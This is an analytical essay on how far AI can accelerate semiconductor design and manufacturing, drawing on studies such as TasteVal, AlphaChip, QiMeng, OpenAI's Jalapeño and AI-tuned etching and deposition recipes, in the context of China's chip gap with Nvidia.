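Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds for improving the software around an AI model, to months for improving training methods, to decades for designing a successor to EUV lithography. Suppose a new lithography method takes 20 years to develop and makes chips ten times better, which is equivalent to doubling performance every six years. A design team that improves its chips by only 20 percent a year doubles performance in under four years, and after 20 years its chips are 38 times better. These numbers are hypothetical, and design gains of that size may not continue for 20 years on an unchanged manufacturing process. But they show how small, frequent improvements can add up to more than a large improvement that takes decades.

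This favours better chip designs over new tools, since fabs can often start making a new design without delay, as Forethought points out.

Delays also limit how fast a loop can become. Ord describes a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with the speed becoming infinite after four years.

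If making and installing the chips adds a year to each round, and faster thinking cannot shorten that year, the rounds take 3 years, then 2, then 1.5, then 1.25. Ten doublings then take about 14 years instead of slightly under 4, and chip speed never doubles more than once a year. Ord expects something like this because he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the rounds indefinitely. If each round keeps multiplying performance by the same factor, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. It could keep accelerating only if each round brought a larger gain than the one before.

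Forethought replies that AI would shorten the delays too, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories. This is plausible, since few of today's delays are as short as physics allows. But finding each shortcut and putting it into practice also takes time. Chan and colleagues chose to study software alone partly because hardware improvements usually depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles.

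### When experiments are scarce

Suppose AI increases the thinking labour in chip research tenfold while the number of experiments stays the same. Fabs run no more test wafers than before, and toolmakers build no more prototypes. How much does total research input rise?

The answer depends on how well thinking can stand in for experiments. Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas function when one input can replace another fairly well. With equal weights for labour (L) and experiments (X), it gives

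**research input = √(L × X) = √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.2.**

If the two complement each other, so that each is of little use without the other, the harmonic mean is a better description:

**research input = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/X) = 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 1.8.**

If progress is proportional to research input, work that would have taken ten years takes about three in the first case and five and a half in the second. The difference widens as labour grows.

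| Increase in thinking labour | Research input if it substitutes fairly well | Research input if it complements experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 1.998-fold |

In the right-hand column, research input can at most double, even with unlimited labour, because 1/L shrinks towards zero as L grows but the 1 in the denominator stays. In that case, millions of AI researchers would achieve hardly more than a staff a few times the present size.

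This affects the 65 percent estimate. When Davidson and colleagues multiply five doublings by 0.6, they treat research as a Cobb–Douglas function in which thinking has a weight of 60 percent, so each doubling of thinking labour always brings three doublings of performance. With the harmonic mean, each further doubling of labour brings less, and r eventually falls below 1 however high the historical returns were. Whether the chip technology loop accelerates may therefore depend more on how well thinking can replace experiments than on whether the historical figure is 5 or 2.5.

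In a more general model of the same problem, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. By these criteria, AI should speed up chip design more than the development of manufacturing processes. A design team can simulate a circuit thousands of times before sending it for fabrication, while a process engineer testing how a new etching recipe affects yield usually has to process real wafers.

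However, the number of experiments can grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more compute and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include a similar effect in a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They assume that AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and find that growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

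The result comes from a simple model, but it shows why experiments constrain research more over two or three years than over twenty. Money helps less when a country cannot buy the equipment. SMIC needs its limited supply of scanners to make chips for sale, and every test wafer takes up scanner time.

### Can AI make do with fewer experiments?

A good researcher chooses experiments that settle a question and skips those whose results are easy to guess. If AI did this better than people, it could learn more from the same number of test wafers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research, where experiments consist of running code.

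Jaffe and Sherburn set eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task.

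The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could typically match their results with less than half the computing time. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

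Thinking also seemed to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, its efficiency rose by 38 percent, though this could be due to chance. The model started writing down predictions before each experiment and setting conditions for stopping it early.

If chip researchers got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, the harmonic mean in the earlier example would rise from 1.8 to 3.7, and its upper limit from 2 to 4.6. When experiments are the bottleneck, choosing them well helps more than adding any number of researchers.

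There are good reasons to doubt that the figure carries over to chips. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that could be scored reliably and quickly, typically in under ten minutes. In another test, they hid the scores on four tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But if Opus 5.5 lost half its advantage in the same way, the harmonic mean would fall back to about 2.

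The models were also worse than the strongest human experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This habit would be a problem in a fab, where yield can vary between batches of wafers for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

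Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 final submissions for ideas that were not already in the literature, and it found none either. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs also contained none. The human experts did no better, since 92 percent of their submissions tuned or combined known methods and the rest modified them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for an invention. The test is therefore better evidence about improving existing designs and processes, where tuning and recombining can achieve a lot, than about finding a new kind of device.

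AI might eventually make many experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier trials. A crude forecast is that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. The models had closed about half of the gap between that forecast's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of the gap by around October 2030. Predicting the results of chip research similarly well would be very valuable, but models would need data from fabs, which keep most of it secret.

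AI can make progress in mathematics without running experiments. If a proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. Chan and colleagues note that AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast, verifiable feedback, and that research in fields like biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Ord also warns that AI may stop improving at tasks where there is no clear way to check the answers.

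Software can prove that a circuit's logic is correct and estimate how fast it will run. But no program can certify that a new material will survive hundreds of manufacturing steps, or that a lithography machine will stay aligned over thousands of wafers. AI is therefore likely to speed up circuit design first, manufacturing processes more slowly, and the development of new lithography machines last. This order is a disadvantage for China, whose largest technical gap is in lithography.

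## What has AI achieved in chip design?

AI has made circuits in commercial chips smaller and faster, and it has probably shortened some design projects. Most published gains are 10 percent or less on one part of a chip. The best results come from American companies, which can have their chips made at TSMC.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

A chip contains large blocks called macros, mostly memories, among millions of tiny logic cells. Engineers have to decide where each macro goes. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which slow the chip down and waste power. With hundreds of macros, there are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

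Google's AlphaChip learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software tries to improve its score. It lays a grid over the chip and puts the macros down one at a time. Another program then fits the logic cells around them, and AlphaChip receives a score based on

**cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion.**

Density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. A lower cost is better. Engineers care about a layout's real speed and power, but the cost only approximates these because calculating them takes much more processing.

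Google's researchers wrote in Nature in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google's own AI chip, the TPU, used 10 AlphaChip layouts in a 2020 version, 15 in a 2021 version and 25 in a 2022 version.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

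Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had severely weakened AlphaChip. They said the critics had not trained it on earlier chips, although its main advantage is that it can learn from them, and had given it a twentieth as many programs for collecting experience. They said the critics had also stopped training too early and used designs for old 45- and 12-nanometre processes. In Google's own blind test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 layouts to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Nature investigated the 2021 paper and upheld it.

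Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then revised their study to address these objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing still achieved a lower cost in six of nine cases, though AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in six of nine. The table shows one of the larger designs, a four-core processor on a 45-nanometre process. The timing column shows the total time by which signals arrive late, so lower is better there too.

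| Method | Cost | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.02 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

The human layout scored worst on the cost function but had the best timing, while simulated annealing scored best on the cost function but had the worst timing. At least on this design, a program could get very good at minimizing the cost function without producing a better chip. Human experts also beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with large designs.

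Google's TPU designers evidently find AlphaChip useful, and it may work better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because Google has not released all of the data and code. The dispute is not very important for a lagging country, because ordinary tools place macros about as well, and the code for the improved simulated annealing is free to download.

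### A smaller arithmetic circuit from AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve computer programs. The model proposes changes, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system improved a circuit that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in AI. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits and removed them by rewriting the circuit's description in Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe circuits. After checking that the new version still gave correct results, engineers put it into an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip.

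Google has not said how much space or power this saved. A large improvement to one part of a system can have a small effect on the whole. In the same announcement, for example, Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important piece of its training software 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Researchers at Berkeley have used it to build ArchAgent, which designs rules for what data a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, should discard to make room for new data. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days ArchAgent found a rule that let processors complete 5.3 percent more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule on a set of Google's workloads.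 On a benchmark that researchers had been optimising for many years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said that people still did much of the high-level thinking.

### QiMeng's automatically designed processors

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a more ambitious project, QiMeng, which aims to design entire processors automatically. *QiMeng* (2025) reports that the project's first processor took five hours to design, not counting the physical layout. The system derived the circuit's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, whereas most AI design tools start from code written by an engineer. The chip ran the Linux operating system and performed about as well as an Intel 486, a processor from around 1990. According to Lu, in *China looks to AI-generated chip design as US tightens EDA chokehold*, the team sent the design to be manufactured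 on a 65-nanometre process in December 2021.

The first processor was slow partly because it carried out one instruction at a time. Modern processors run several at once, but an instruction that needs the result of an earlier one normally has to wait for it. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a second processor that avoids some of this waiting by predicting the result. The system that designed it used simulated annealing to choose which of the processor's internal values to keep in a small buffer. It then built a circuit that makes a prediction only when the stored values determine the result. Nobody can correct the circuit after manufacture, so a solver that proves logical statements checked that its predictions were always right. The predictor covered 70 percent of the cases in which one instruction depended on another, compared with 75 percent for a predictor designed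 by people.

The new processor scored about 380 times higher than the first, which put it level with Arm's Cortex-A53, a common processor of the 2010s. But the score came from a simulation of Dhrystone, a small test program from 1984. When Cheng, Zhang and colleagues ran the design on a reprogrammable chip, it took an average of 2.3 clock cycles per instruction. A processor that usually ran several instructions at once would average less than one. The project's leader, Chen Yunji, also compared the processor to the A53 in November 2026, according to Yicai's *当AI开始“造芯”，人类最需要哪种能力？* (2026). He expected AI to match human designers eventually.

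QiMeng is impressive as automation. The second processor has about 17 million logic gates, the basic units of a circuit, while a language model working with engineers in 2023 produced a processor with about 1,000. But Chinese companies can already design processors far better than an A53, so QiMeng has not yet given China a chip it lacked. Designing an AI chip is also a different problem, because much of the chip's performance depends on moving data between memory and thousands of simple arithmetic units. The project could still eventually help China design AI chips, because several of its researchers work at Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company.

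### How much of Jalapeño did AI design?

Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running trained AI models) that OpenAI developed with the American company Broadcom, is the best evidence so far that AI can help design a leading AI chip. OpenAI (2026) announced that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and called this probably the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. It credited its own AI models, close work between software and hardware engineers, and Broadcom's experience for the speed.

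The nine-month figure excludes some of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a total of about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Such projects usually take 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), though the starting point for that range is also unclear. OpenAI was quick by either measure, especially for a team designing its first chip.

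AI explored different ways of building circuits, shortened the cycle of testing and revising them, and improved the arithmetic units. OpenAI says this made the matrix units 10 percent smaller and another group of arithmetic units 8 percent smaller. If these units together filled half of the chip, its total area would shrink by 4 to 5 percent. AI also improved the speed and power use of these circuits, but OpenAI has not disclosed by how much.

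The chip is very good. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison. Like Jalapeño, Rubin uses TSMC's N3P process and the latest high-bandwidth memory. A revised Jalapeño should do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 700 watts, while a Rubin die of similar size does 17.5 quadrillion on 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño would then do between about the same number of operations per watt as Rubin and a quarter more. In early tests, it also did more work per megawatt than Rubin, but those tests were simpler than the long conversations and multi-step tasks that such chips handle in practice.

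It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this, because nobody has designed the same chip without it. Shan and colleagues see the quick schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention OpenAI's money, sensible decisions and strong team. The largest gains in efficiency seem to come from an architecture that moves less data. On the other hand, OpenAI finished the design in November 2025, so the models that helped with it were at least a year older than those of December 2026. The next generation of Jalapeño should be a better test.

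AI has had a larger measured effect on Jalapeño's software. A chip needs carefully written low-level programs, called kernels, to use its circuits well. For selected parts of one model, AI wrote kernels that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI also used AI to get three models running well on the chip within two months, though it had not planned to support them.

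Better kernels could be more useful to Huawei than a 10 percent smaller circuit, because poor software limits the performance of the chips it has already sold. For example, if better kernels raised the share of an Ascend chip's capacity that does useful work from 30 to 40 percent, the chip's owner would get a third more compute without a new chip, a fab or extra memory.

### The agents on sale

Chip companies can also buy AI design tools. Synopsys, one of the two largest EDA companies, sells DSO.ai, which searches for good combinations of settings and design choices. Synopsys says its customers have used DSO.ai for more than 100 tape-outs, with productivity gains of over threefold and power savings of 25 percent in the best case, according to Tom's Hardware. Cadence, the other large EDA company, sells a similar tool called Cerebrus.

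Newer products are agents, AI systems that write circuit code, run the design software, read the results and try again. OpenAI and Synopsys announced in September 2026 that they would develop a model called GPT-Synopsys to do this. ChipAgents, a start-up, said in July that more than 120 semiconductor companies were using its agents. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators, raised $300 million in January at a valuation of $4 billion, and plans to sell custom chips and designs. Another start-up, Cognichip, says it can cut design times from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). Sales and investment show high expectations for these agents, but they don't measure how much better or faster the chips are.

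A rough calculation gives some idea of what agents could do. Huxiu cites a ChipAgents estimate that checking a design takes about 60 percent of engineers' time and writing the circuit code another 25 percent. If agents made both ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the total work would fall to

**0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 10 = 0.235**

of its former level, a little over a fourfold speed-up. If they only made both twice as fast, the speed-up would be 1.7-fold.

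Checking is the harder part to speed up safely. If a design has errors, a second tape-out can cost over ten million dollars and delay the chip by several months. Yicai reports that the chairman of Piotech, a Chinese equipment maker, said only 5 percent of chip projects in 2026 worked the first time, down from 32 percent in 2012. The drop does not show that AI makes errors more common, because designs have become much more complicated since 2012. But if agents already caught most serious mistakes across the industry, the success rate should be rising.

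Agents also learn slowly from physical design. A circuit that looks better in an early estimate is often no better after layout, and Huxiu notes that finding out can take days. The most useful training data, records of real designs and what went wrong with them, stay inside chip companies. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and a prominent critic of AlphaChip, sees more immediate value in using AI for routine tasks. For example, he told Tom's Hardware that turning an engineer's description of a chip's power wiring into a formal specification now takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days.

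### How much can design gain without a better process?

The evidence that design can achieve a lot on its own comes mainly from people. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained in a 2023 keynote, Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), how the company's chips had become about a thousand times faster at inference in a decade. His slide credits number formats with a factor of about 16, complex instructions with 12.5 and the manufacturing process with only 2.5. These multiply to 500, which leaves a factor of about 2 for sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero:

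**16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000.**

Complex instructions save energy because one command starts a block of multiplications. Shorter numbers save circuit area as well as data. An 8-bit number is a quarter as long as a 32-bit number, but a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs only about a sixteenth of the area. This probably explains why The Next Platform, reporting on Dally's figures, gave shorter numbers a factor of 4 and credited more of the gain to architecture. Both versions attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process. By June 2026, Dally described a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, still mostly from sources other than the process, according to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

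This is encouraging for a country without EUV. Dally's research team, which contributed to the thousandfold gain, had just over 300 people, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*. Many more engineers turned their ideas into products, but AI could still cheaply multiply this kind of work, which needs far fewer machines than a new generation of lithography.

However, the factor of 2.5 understates the importance of manufacturing. Nvidia's 2012 chip had 7.1 billion transistors and its 2022 chip, the H100, had 80 billion. Without a denser process, Nvidia would not have had room for all the extra arithmetic units. The gains depended on both design and process, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary. The estimate that holds number length fixed, which attributes a factor of 7.2 to architecture and 4.9 to transistors, is a better guide to possible future gains from design.

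The gains from shorter numbers are also close to running out. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before a number is a single bit. In 2023 Dally warned that simply switching from 8 bits to 4 would make AI models much less accurate. Nvidia found better ways to scale the numbers, and a test chip that used them did about ten times as many operations per watt as the H100 generation. So there was more room for improvement than the bit count suggested, but Nvidia has already used much of it.

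Huawei can still get some of these gains by following Nvidia. For example, its Ascend 910C could natively process 8-bit whole numbers but not FP8, an 8-bit format that can also represent fractions, and the 950 added FP8. AI could help Huawei adopt such ideas faster, but this would only help it catch up. To leapfrog Nvidia, it would need a design idea that Nvidia did not have and could not soon use.

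### Could the leader copy a better design?

Nvidia could copy most good design ideas. Companies describe their chips at conferences, and a competitor can buy a chip and study it. Exact layouts are hard to transfer because each is designed for a particular manufacturing process, but a better number format or way of arranging memory works in any modern fab. A design lead might therefore last only until the competitor's next chip. If AI made design projects faster, the lead would be even shorter, because the competitor can use similar tools.

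Some designs, such as chips that tolerate defects, would help a lagging country more than the leader. OpenAI's Jalapeño shows how one might work. It has 64 sections, each with its own share of the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and OpenAI built in ways to use chips with faulty parts. At the defect rate estimated earlier for SMIC, an 800-square-millimetre die has about two defects on average. Only 12 percent of dies have none, but about 65 percent have two or fewer. If each defect disabled one section and Huawei could sell chips with 62 working sections, its yield would rise from 12 to 65 percent, while each chip would lose only 3 percent of its performance.

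This calculation is optimistic, because some defects hit parts that have no spare. The technique is also old. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing units switched on, and Huawei presumably does something similar. Still, a fab with many defects gains more from each improvement in defect tolerance than TSMC does, so it would be sensible for China to use AI for this.

The gains so far are small compared with the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If AI made all of Huawei's circuits 10 percent smaller and the company used the space to fit more of them, its output in 2026 would rise from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's to a little over 4 percent, provided memory did not limit output. If Huawei improved its chips by a factor of 1.9, Jalapeño's best advantage over Blackwell, and Nvidia did not improve its own, Huawei's output would reach about 7 percent of Nvidia's. To match Nvidia through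 design alone, Huawei would need a gain of more than 25-fold that Nvidia could not copy.

### China's design software

AI agents need electronic design automation (EDA) software to test their designs, and three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, receive over 90 percent of the world's EDA revenue. Huxiu attributes their market share to decades of research, close work with fabs and large libraries of tested circuit blocks. Customers have also written their own scripts around these tools and would have to check everything again if they switched.

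The United States has restricted software for designing the newest kind of transistor since 2022. In late May 2025 it greatly extended the restrictions, telling the three companies they needed licences to sell EDA software to China, but dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement. Six weeks was too short to show how Chinese designers would cope with a lasting ban. Huawei's experience covers a longer period. Washington has limited the company's access to American technology since 2019, yet it has continued to release new chips, and its main difficulty is getting them manufactured.

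AI could weaken this form of control, because EDA tools are software and AI has become very good at writing software. Woz Ahmed, a former executive at the British chip designer Imagination, told Lu that AI was China's best hope for building its own tools but needed a lot of relevant training data. Chinese companies have data from their own designs and from SMIC's processes, but much less from the most advanced processes, where a design tool has to predict effects that only the fab has measured.

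AI could also make American tools harder for Chinese designers to give up. GPT-Synopsys will learn to operate Synopsys's software, and if such agents become much better than ordinary methods, a designer who lost access would lose both the tool and the agent trained to use it. China would then need to build capable agents around its own tools. The QiMeng team has shown that Chinese researchers can automate much of a processor's design, but it still used an American reprogrammable chip to test its second processor.

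## What has AI achieved in chip manufacturing and materials?

AI can tune known manufacturing steps with fewer trials than engineers need, though this has been shown mostly in simulation so far. No good public evidence yet shows that AI has raised the yield of an advanced fab or found a new process or material that such a fab uses. AI's record in manufacturing matters more for China than its better record in design, because China's shortfall comes mostly from manufacturing.

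### Why AI has little to learn from

Engineers call the settings for a manufacturing step a recipe. In plasma etching, where an electrically charged gas removes material from the wafer, the recipe sets the pressure, temperature, power and flow of several gases. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven settings for a single etching step. If each had only ten possible values, there would be 100 billion recipes. The settings also affect one another, so an engineer can't find the best pressure first and then the best power.

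Each trial of an etching recipe uses up a wafer and takes time on an etching machine and an electron microscope. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, put the cost of a trial at more than $1,000 and note that engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes for a process. A hundred wafers are far too few for an AI program to predict the results of etching to the width of an atom, whereas the programs that mastered chess and Go had huge amounts of cheap data.

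Most existing data stays inside a few companies. *SemiFA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write reports about failed chips, suggests that this secrecy is a likely reason researchers have done so little with the messages that chipmaking machines exchange. But even if SMIC obtained TSMC's data, the data might help less than expected, because a recipe depends on the machine that runs it. SMIC's own wafers are probably its best source of data, and the company has pushed DUV further than fabs with access to EUV have needed to.

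### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, built a game from a simulation of one manufacturing step, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players tried to produce a hole with the right dimensions as cheaply as possible. They submitted recipes in batches and received measurements and images of the resulting holes. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000.

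Six process engineers with doctorates played the game. Three had more than seven years of experience and three had less than one. Their results were compared with those of three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The algorithms had no built-in information about etching, and each ran 100 times. Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it.

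| Player | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | More than $105,000 in 287 of 300 runs |
| One algorithm allowed to run to the end | $739,000 |
| Best engineer, then best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

People did best early on because they knew where to look. The limits the engineer put on each setting raised the chance that a random recipe would work roughly ninetyfold, from about 0.003 percent to 0.27 percent. (The lower figure is uncertain because it implies only about one success in 35,000 tries.) The algorithms did better close to the target. They changed many settings together, while the engineers almost always changed one or two at a time and struggled to meet all the requirements at once.

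The results depended on when the engineer handed over to the algorithm. When the engineer stopped at the earliest of five points, no algorithm beat the engineer's cost in more than 43 percent of its runs. After the middle point, further trials by the engineer raised the cost without helping the algorithms. Kanarik and colleagues do not yet know how to predict the best handover point for a new process.

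The financial saving is modest. If a chip needed 250 such steps and each saved $53,000, the total would be about $13 million, while an advanced fab costs billions. Faster development or a higher yield would be worth much more, but the game did not measure either. It also left out the differences between wafers and between machines that complicate real trials.

### From algorithms to language models

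Gu and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the Lam game, reduced the number of trials further. They trained one neural network to imitate an etching process and another to predict the recipe that would produce a desired hole, and corrected the second network against a model of the machine. Their method took five rounds, compared with at least 20 for the earlier combination of engineer and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer working alone.

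The comparison favors the new method. The "machine" was another simulation, because real trials cost too much, and the count of five rounds excludes the data needed to train the imitation. The method also requires knowing how much a small change in each setting affects the result, which a simulation can calculate directly. If a fab had to measure this by changing the eleven settings one at a time, each round would take 12 trials instead of one, or 60 over the five rounds. The final recipe also used more methane than any of the engineers had considered, and a real chamber might not behave as the simulation predicts at that level.

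Large language models have an advantage over the algorithms in the Lam game because their training data include much of the published work on chipmaking. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a very thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each reaction stops by itself once the surface is full, so the task is to find exposure times long enough to fill it without wasting time.

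The models reported success in 199 of 200 attempts on a simulated reactor, but some of the results were poor. When a slow process started with very short exposures, GPT-5 stopped at an average of 86 percent of full growth. Results also varied considerably between identical attempts. Yanguas-Gil found the models' reasoning sound overall, though their earlier choices sometimes misled them. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

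In September 2026, a team based mainly at Zhejiang University in China reported a test in which Anthropic's Claude models wrote recipes for a real sputtering machine (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*). Sputtering knocks atoms off a block of material and deposits them on a surface. The goal was a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. EUV lithography machines need the same general kind of mirror, but with other materials and much more demanding shapes.

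The agent started from deposition rates in the laboratory's records. Calculations using these rates matched an earlier mirror to within 0.5 percent, but the new mirror's layer pairs missed their target thickness by 20 percent. After people measured the mirror and gave the agent the result, the error fell to 2.26 percent, within the 3 percent limit the team had set beforehand. Another round reduced it to 0.79 percent. One could not reasonably expect better, since three earlier mirrors made with identical timings had differed by 1.7 percent.

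The agent had a lot of help. A separate AI session extracted the deposition rates from the archive, and the researchers amended the agent's instructions seven times. The researchers had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe in the new software but did not, so it is hard to tell why the first attempt went wrong. The correction was fairly simple, because layer thickness grows roughly in proportion to deposition time.

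The records show why AI can't learn a fab's know-how just by reading its files. The sample marked as the best in the series had no recipe or log, only a note that it repeated an earlier run. Another sample had the wrong measurement file attached. The machine's interface also had faults that an experienced operator might notice but an agent could miss. For example, one form of a power supply command failed without an error message, leaving the supply off.

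### Faster and better masks

Graphics processors have already sped up one part of chip manufacturing, calculating the corrections to a photomask's pattern. Nvidia reports that its cuLitho software uses them to do this 40 to 60 times as fast. At 40 times the speed, a two-week calculation would take a little over eight hours.

Most of this gain comes from doing many calculations at once, not from AI. It also does not make the fab 40 times as fast, because the mask maker must still produce the mask and the fab must still process the wafers. Saving two weeks on a year-long project shortens it by 4 percent. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar limit in chip design, where AI can produce new versions of a circuit faster than engineers can check them.

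The extra speed could still improve the chips by making inverse lithography more practical. This method starts from the desired pattern and calculates the mask most likely to print it. Better masks help an existing scanner print more accurately, so software can partly compensate for the limits of older machines. But the calculation also needs a good model of how the light-sensitive chemical and the etching process behave. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* explains that detailed physical models are slow, and that manufacturers widely use simpler etching models fitted to experimental data. If a fab's data is poor, its masks will be wrong however fast it calculates them.

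AI can also help engineers write the rules for these corrections. Such rules can run to tens of thousands of lines, and fixing one bad spot can create another. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at ShanghaiTech University that changes the rules, tests them in commercial lithography software and records what it has learned for the next attempt. In tests, the agent made ten attempts at each of 20 small areas of a chip layout.

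On the layer that forms the transistors' gates, the worst error in each area fell from an average of 18.3 nanometres to 5.4. On the lowest layer of wiring, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. Bayesian optimisation, which could only adjust settings chosen in advance, barely improved on the starting rules. When Li and colleagues stopped the agent from updating its notes, the average on the gate layer was 8.1 nanometres instead of 5.4.

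These are the most impressive gains in the recent work, and the agent achieved them with a fairly small Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B. But Li and colleagues simulated the printing and used an academic 45-nanometre design kit, which is far less advanced than SMIC's best process. The simulated areas totalled 0.002 square millimetres, while each die in Huawei's Ascend 950 covers about 400. The printed gates also became slightly more sensitive to errors in focus and exposure, though the increase stayed within the limit Li and colleagues had set.

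### Virtual fabs and defects

A virtual fab is a computer model of a production line or of a machine in it. If the model is accurate, engineers can try out recipes without using wafers, which would relieve the shortage of experiments. According to Yicai, Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, described the industry's progress with such models at a conference in late 2026. He said that Lam had made certain steps in modelling an etching process up to 30 times as fast, and that an AI platform from the American company Applied Materials can process over a million three-dimensional wafer measurements an hour.

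These figures measure how quickly engineers get an answer, not how often the answer is right. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting etched shapes, cites an earlier neural network that predicted etching bias (the small difference between a pattern before and after etching) with an average error just under 15 percent. That may be accurate enough to rule out bad recipes, but final tuning still requires tests on real wafers.

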